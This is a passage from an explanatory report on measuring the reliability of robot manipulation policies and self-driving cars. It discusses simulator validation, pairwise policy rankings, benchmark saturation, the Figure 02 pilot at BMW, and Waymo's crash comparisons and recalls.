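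The bracket is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 50% and 20% of the time on hardware but 40%, 45% and 10% in simulation. The correlation is high, at 0.93, but the simulator ranks the second-best policy first. The first two policies each have a violation of 10 points and the third has none, so the MMRV is 6.7 points. A simulator that exactly halved every success rate would have a perfect correlation and an MMRV of zero, even though its success rates would be far too low to use as forecasts.

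*REALM* reports a strong correlation between simulated and real scores, both overall and for each changed condition. The violations were small, and the simulated scores were close to the real ones in absolute terms. Sedlacek and colleagues also give a p-value below 0.001, which shows only that the two sets of scores are related.

*REALM* can change 15 things about a task, but the physical comparison covered only five of them, all visual or related to the required movement. It did not test whether simulated results match hardware results when the instruction is reworded. Spread evenly, the 800 pairs give fewer than eight for each combination of policy, task and condition. A correlation across several tasks can also be high because some tasks are harder than others both in simulation and on hardware, whichever policy attempts them.

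This kind of check began with an earlier benchmark, SIMPLER, which adjusts the simulated arm in a similar way and edits the images to look more like the real scene. Sedlacek and colleagues describe it as the only established simulator for testing policies trained only on real data, but say it covers few skills and objects and has a single camera view.

The Toyota team ran three tasks both in simulation and on hardware, and on two of them the policies unexpectedly did better on the physical robot. For turning a mug the right way up, the likely cause was that the simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, while an operator decided when to stop the physical runs. When the researchers cut the physical runs off at the simulator's limit, the success rate became similarly low. They found no explanation for the difference in moving a kiwi to the centre of the table.

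Physical runs can also correct a simulator's results, not just validate them. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 2,000 simulated runs, but in a small set of paired runs its success rate is 15 percentage points lower on hardware than in simulation. A better estimate of its hardware success rate is then 45%. The paired runs limit how precise this correction can be, but if simulation and hardware usually give the same result within each pair, it takes fewer physical runs than measuring the success rate on hardware alone.

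### Testing inside a learned world model

A conventional simulator needs someone to model every object and its physics. A world model that takes motor commands as input could avoid this work. The policy receives a real starting image and outputs an action chunk, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy acts on those. At the end, a person or a second model judges from the generated video whether the task succeeded. (π0.7's picture generator, which takes no motor commands, could not do this job.)

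Sedlacek and colleagues see two main weaknesses in world models. First, researchers cannot set an object's mass, its exact position or the lighting, so world models are poorly suited to experiments that change one thing at a time. Second, the physics is not guaranteed to be right. A conventional simulator may use the wrong friction, but it applies the same friction every time, and objects in it do not usually vanish.

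Policies often fail by missing a grasp by less than a centimetre. If a world model is trained mostly on successful demonstrations, its data contains many examples of grippers closing on an object and few of them closing just beside it. The model may then generate a successful grasp where the real robot would have missed. This error inflates the scores of weak policies most, so it could also change the ranking. A world model therefore needs the same paired comparison with hardware as any simulator, including failed runs.

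### Comparing policies at many sites

Researchers can compare two policies by running them one after the other in the same scene, without making scenes identical across laboratories. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with Franka arms at seven universities. An evaluator chooses any scene and instruction, then receives two policies from a central server without knowing which they are. After running both, the evaluator gives each a progress score and says which was better and why.

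A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. In the simplest version, each policy has an ability θ, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If policy A beats policy B 70% of the time and B beats policy C 70% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C about 84% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty, because when two policies both fail at an impossible task, the result doesn't show which is better.

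Evaluators collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from all the rollouts more closely than did the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy had 44 attempts across 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

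This comparison favoured *RoboArena* somewhat, because its pairwise evaluations used the same scenes and tasks as the reference ranking, while the conventional test used different ones. It is still plausible that a few attempts at hundreds of tasks reveal more about a policy meant to work anywhere than many attempts at 17 tasks.

The method's rankings do not include success rates, so the top policy may still fail at most jobs. Evaluators often preferred one policy when both had made equal progress, for instance because it moved more confidently, which may not matter to a user. Because everything changes between comparisons, the results cannot show how one change, such as moving a camera, affects performance.

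*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger version in September and October 2026, with paid operators, four kinds of robot and 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. It compared five VLAs and three general-purpose language models in 5,699 pairs, each with a different task. No system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that the evaluators had rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. In 901 direct comparisons with VLAs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made 12 and 11 percentage points more progress on average, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

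Nguyen and colleagues needed 400 to 500 comparisons to reach about 90% agreement with the final ranking when software favoured pairs whose order was still uncertain, compared with roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly.

### Near-perfect scores on older benchmarks

On LIBERO's unchanged tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time and π0 94.2%. In RoboDojo's simulator, policies of the same two designs succeeded only 0.02% and 1.5% of the time. Each policy had trained on demonstrations from the benchmark it was tested on. OpenVLA-OFT's RoboDojo score is so low that an unsuitable training set-up may be partly responsible, but most of the 30 policies tested there did badly.

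LIBERO is easy to saturate because its test scenes closely resemble its demonstrations. The LIBERO-Plus tests found that a policy can do well by repeating familiar movements. Once scores approach 100%, policies become hard to tell apart. Distinguishing a 97% success rate from 99% takes about 770 trials of each policy, and even a few faulty tasks can determine the ranking. The Toyota team aimed for tasks with a success rate near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to detect.

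RoboDojo's open tasks are so hard that the results barely help rank the 30 policies tested. The best policy succeeded 1.7% of the time, and several never succeeded. The test may become informative as policies improve, and later saturate too.

RoboDojo's organisers make it harder for developers to tune their models to the public test by also running each submitted policy on secret scenes. To get a verified place on the public ranking, a developer has to release the trained model, code and settings, and the organisers publish videos of the runs. These rules protect against tuning to particular layouts, but they do little to stop a company from training its model on thousands of recorded demonstrations of the 42 tasks.

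### Whether a task is new

Many of the most interesting claims about robot policies concern tasks the policies never trained on. Ai and colleagues conceded that π0.7's dataset is too large for them to say with certainty which tasks those are. The Toyota team had the same difficulty with a much smaller dataset. In simulation, the team could build a new kitchen and exclude all of that kitchen's tasks from the broad training. On hardware, after years of collecting demonstrations of hundreds of tasks, it struggled to think of new ones that were meaningfully different. It settled on long tasks with many steps, such as coring and slicing an apple.

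Those tasks are also harder, so a low score could be due to either their difficulty or their novelty. Simple new tasks avoid this problem, but they are likely to resemble something in the data.

Removing a task's data and retraining would give a clearer answer, but retraining a large model is expensive, and someone still has to decide which related recordings count as the same task. Evaluators can also invent the tasks after training, as those in *RoboColosseum* did. This rules out deliberate preparation, but the tasks may still be familiar, since a person who makes up a job on the spot in a library will often ask the robot to pick up a cup.

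A more modest and more useful report would describe how far the test differed from training instead of giving a yes or no. For example, the robot might have handled the object before but never with this tool, or done the task but never with this arm.

### How a high figure and a low one can both be correct

Most of the figures below belong to the same model, π0.5.

| Test on physical robots | What the policy had trained on | Success |
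|---|---|---|
| π0.5, five tasks with two YAM arms (*RoboColosseum*) | 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site | 93.6% |
| π0.5, five tasks with a Franka arm (*RoboColosseum*) | The same | 84% |
| π0.5, 18 tasks with three robots (RoboDojo) | 100 demonstrations per task, on the same kind of robot | 12.8% |
| Best of eight systems in any category, tasks invented on the spot (*RoboColosseum*) | Nothing specific to the task | 13% at most |
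| Helix 2.5, three chores in 30 homes | The same chores in other places | 56% |

The first and fourth rows come from the same study. After 100 demonstrations with the same robot in the same surroundings, π0.5 is good at opening a drawer or sweeping with a dustpan. No policy tested, including π0.5, is reliable when given an unfamiliar request in an unfamiliar food court. A company's figure of above 90% for a robot at its own workstation and a benchmark's figure of 13% for new tasks in new places may therefore both be accurate.

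The number of demonstrations doesn't explain the gap between 93.6% and 12.8%, because π0.5 had 100 demonstrations of every task in both cases. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. The results are much closer on similar tasks. π0.5 stacked bowls in 60% of attempts in RoboDojo and 92% in *RoboColosseum*, and it stood bottles upright in 50% and 80%, although the robots were different and there were few trials. RoboDojo also includes inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and packing a backpack, which π0.5 managed in 0 to 10% of attempts.

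Task length has a similar effect, because every extra step is another chance to fail. A tester can also raise or lower a success rate by allowing more time, accepting a looser fold or starting the objects in a wider range of positions. The Toyota team therefore puts little weight on its absolute success rates and relies on the differences between policies in the same trial.

Even those differences may not carry over to another robot or task. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rankings of fine-tuned policies on different robots and found a Kendall's W of 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Rankings without task-specific training also poorly predicted the rankings after it. On the Franka arm, with the same 100 demonstrations per task, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but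 put the marker in its holder in 22 of 25 attempts.

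## Records from robots and vehicles in use

A trial of 50 attempts is very unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, or a part that fails after months of heat. Daily use can reveal both. If a fault occurs at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that a fleet drives *n* miles without it is

$$P(\text{no event}) = e^{-rn}$$

This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once per million miles, a fleet must therefore drive about three million miles without the fault. Strictly, the count should restart whenever engineers change the software, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, pools the miles from all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results.

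Records of daily use also have a weakness that the blind trials at Toyota avoided. The company that runs the machine chooses the place, the task and the hours, and usually keeps the records.

### Hours, output, interventions and crashes

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours run | Whether the hardware and software last | An hour of easy, repetitive work counts as much as an hour of difficult work |
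| Throughput | How much useful work the machine does | The total leaves out damage and the time people spend putting mistakes right |
| Interventions | How much supervision the machine needs | The operator decides what counts, and a supervisor who waits longer records fewer |
| Crashes per mile | How often harm occurs for a given amount of driving | The rate depends on the roads, the hours and the smallest contact that counts |

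California publishes information on when safety drivers take control of self-driving cars during testing. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nervous drivers take control more often, and so do drivers on difficult streets. A lower takeover rate is therefore weak evidence of a better car unless the routes and the instructions to drivers stayed the same.

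The crashes and miles used to calculate a crash rate need to come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles it gives for human drivers. But the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses, while the autonomous miles come only from California. The paper urges caution about the comparison.

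A self-driving company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of *vehicles* in crashes per mile, not the number of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. For the United States in 2022, Waymo calculates 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number as the human baseline would make a self-driving fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it was.

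### Two failures a day

Suppose a household robot does 200 small tasks a day, such as putting away a mug, and succeeds at 99% of them. It will fail twice a day on average, or 730 times a year, and only 13% of days will pass without a failure. If one failure in a hundred breaks something, the household loses a mug or a plate about every 50 days.

The robot would need a success rate of 99.983% to fail only once a month. Showing this would take about 18,000 tasks in a row without a failure, or 90 days of work. A robot that succeeded in all of thirty attempts could still fail more than 20 times a day.

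### Figure 02 at BMW

A factory can keep a robot's task the same for months. In 2025, Figure's humanoid robot Figure 02 picked up sheet metal parts and positioned them for welding in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group reports that over ten months the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars.

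These totals work out at 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about three parts per car. They also show that the robots did not run full shifts for the whole ten months. One robot on that schedule would accumulate over 2,100 hours, and Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says that two robots shared the 1,250. Part of the explanation is probably that a testing period came before the full deployment, as Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes. (Figure counts 11 months for the whole project.)

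The project's targets were more than 99% accuracy in placing parts and zero human interventions, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. At 72 parts an hour, a ten-hour shift has 720 placements, so exactly 99% accuracy would leave about seven misplaced parts per shift. Unless the robot could correct most of those itself, a shift without intervention would require much higher accuracy. The robot would have to place 99.9% of parts correctly for even half of all shifts to pass without a misplaced part.

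The pilot is good evidence that humanoids can repeat one task in a working factory for months. However, the totals for parts moved and hours run don't show how often the robots failed or whether they met their targets. To calculate reliability, we would also need to know how many parts the robots misplaced, how often they stopped, how often people intervened, and whether somebody stood by to help.

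The deployment revealed a weakness that a short trial could have missed. heise online reports few hardware failures, but the compact forearm was vulnerable to heat. The forearm held a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. Engineers later connected the computer directly to the wrist's motor control, which improved reliability and made the heat easier to manage.

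BMW has since begun a project with the successor model, Figure 03. This suggests that BMW was satisfied with the pilot, although it may also have continued because it expects later robots to be better.

### Waymo's crash record

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any machines that rely on learned models to act in the physical world. Companies combine these models with maps and conventional software, so the record describes the whole system.

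Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city, while other companies release little or nothing, so outsiders can calculate a detailed crash rate only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company by comparing only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often the cars crash.

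The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas. Both figures exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

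The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report a scrape to the police. The three researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. They also counted the "maybe" cases.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which incidents are judged serious enough to report. The sample contained 372 driverless Waymo incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 4.06. The researchers judged only 64 of these serious enough to report, which gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60 to 75%). A few misjudged cases or a small error in the mileage could not reverse this result. The two rates would be equal only if about 200 incidents had been counted, or if Waymo had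 overstated its miles threefold.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, but that estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval includes zero difference.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It used 127 million miles of driving up to September 2025 and compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, weighted to match the places, days and times at which Waymo's cars drove.

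| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77 to 88% |
| An airbag deployment | 86% fewer | 80 to 93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer | 78 to 100% |

Waymo's cars drive in dense districts and late at night more often than most people do. Crash rates are higher in those conditions, so the weighting favours Waymo. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people who drove the same mix of miles would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. If the factor were 1.5, removing the weighting would shrink an 82% reduction to 73%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it.

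Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. At the rate Teoh and colleagues measured, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. With so few expected, a standard statistical test would detect an improvement only if Waymo's cars had been involved in at most one fatal crash.

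### Which human drivers to compare with

Both studies found that Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they used very different numbers. The table compares the independent study with the figures on Waymo's website, which cover all 271 million miles. Rates are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, Waymo | Waymo's cars, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's cars, Waymo |
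|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.52 |

Waymo counts every alleged injury, including minor ones that the independent researchers left out, so the rates for its own cars are higher. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by nearly half. In San Francisco, that adjustment would raise the human rate from 1.27 to only about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo used the city and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

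Waymo's comparison group is probably closer to its own driving, but the choice of group has a large effect on the result. If human drivers in San Francisco had 1.87 injury crashes per million miles instead of 6.71, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower than theirs instead of 90%. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

### The limits of the service area

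These results apply only to surface streets in a few American cities, none of which gets much snow. In the independent study, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this difference is nearly meaningless because it is based on only two crashes in about half a million miles.

A company can also change where and when its cars drive in response to a problem. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The final repair was not ready, so Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps in the meantime. NHTSA says every affected car had the update by 20 April. This was sensible, but it makes the comparison with human drivers less even. If the cars stay out of a storm that people drive through, records matched by place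 and hour will still differ in weather.

The crash rates don't show why Waymo's cars do better. The cars don't get drunk or tired, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit, so part of the advantage may have little to do with how well the models handle difficult situations. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 reportable crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

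### Faults that came back after a repair

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times. The Washington Times (2026) lists one case in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay area on 18 May, when the cars drove between cones closing a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

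Twelve of the 13 cases happened on two days. Cars in a fleet run similar software, so an unusual road layout that causes an error in one car can cause the same error in others. Human drivers' mistakes are more independent. The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent, so they may be too narrow for a fault that affects many cars at once.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall. The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the later recall. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November.

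California barred the cars from its freeways that month, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. Waymo also issued a second recall and was still working on a repair on 20 November, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. Nobody was hurt in the autumn incidents and the cars hit nothing, so the incidents would not count towards a crash rate even if the comparisons included freeways.

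Another failure involved memory. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong, passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal and collided with a vehicle that had been out of view. Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. RoboDojo tests a similar ability with tasks in which an object disappears from view, but a mistake there only lowers a score. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause and finished updating its cars on 6 November.

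Waymo's cars also stopped for school buses and then set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo said all affected cars had new software by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes the company as saying it had received no citations since March 2026.

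Much of the evidence came from outside the company. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. No outside body monitors a robot in a private home in this way, so if it narrowly misses a child or puts a hot pan beside a curtain, perhaps nobody will find out.

### People who help from a distance

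A Waymo car in an unusual situation can contact an employee, who gives it more information about its surroundings. The company calls this remote assistance. Waymo says an independent audit found that the programme follows industry best practice and that the cars are autonomous by that standard. Waymo doesn't say in its explanation how often the cars contact employees.

Advice of this kind differs from remote driving because the software still controls the car's movement, but NHTSA's crash database doesn't separate the two. Teoh and colleagues found that every driverless Cruise crash in their sample was coded as having a remote operator or assistant. (Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless service in 2023.) Every driverless Waymo crash was coded as having none, although Waymo also uses remote assistance.

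Who solved a problem matters a lot for a claim about what the model can do, even if it matters little to a passenger who wants to arrive safely. Suppose the household robot with 200 tasks a day finishes 188 alone, asks for help with ten and fails at two. If the remote helper solves all ten, the company can truthfully report a success rate of 99%. That figure is useful, but it describes the robot and the helper together, and the policy's success rate without help is 94%.

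Human help also limits how cheaply a company can expand. If each robot makes ten three-minute requests a day, it needs half an hour of help, so one person on an eight-hour shift could support at most 16 robots, and fewer if requests overlapped. In a home, the help can also reduce privacy, since the helper may have to look through the robot's cameras.

Remote assistance works best when the machine detects that it is in trouble. A car won't request help with a construction zone it hasn't recognised, nor will a robot report a dropped mug if it still registers the mug as held. Assistance can therefore remove many harmless delays from a record but leave in the mistakes that the machine doesn't detect, which may be more dangerous.

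### Reliability in narrow and open settings

Robots that handle objects are most reliable in narrow settings. π∗0.6 succeeded in at least about 90% of attempts on most of the tasks it had practised, and BMW's project aimed for over 99% on a single task. Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in 30 unfamiliar homes.

Waymo's cars seem to be an exception because this measure counts only injury crashes, which happen once per 1.5 million miles on public streets. An injury crash is much rarer and more serious than an untidy towel. A ride counts as a success by this measure even if the car stops needlessly, takes a wrong turn, or drives through a closed construction zone without hitting anyone. If Figure counted only the chores in which its robot injured somebody, its failure rate would presumably be far below 44%.

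Driving also mostly avoids contact with objects, which causes most failures in manipulation. A kitchen robot has to touch things, often with less than a centimetre to spare. Roads have standard markings and rules that drawers and laundry lack, and Waymo can keep its cars away from streets or weather they can't handle. Developers could similarly prevent a household robot from carrying knives or boiling water, but each restriction would make the robot less useful as well as safer.

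The closest equivalent of Waymo's record for a household robot would be its rate of injuries and breakages per thousand hours, compared with the rate for people doing the same chores in similar homes. Companies would have to report both incidents and the hours their robots worked, and someone would have to measure how often people hurt themselves or others and break things while doing chores.
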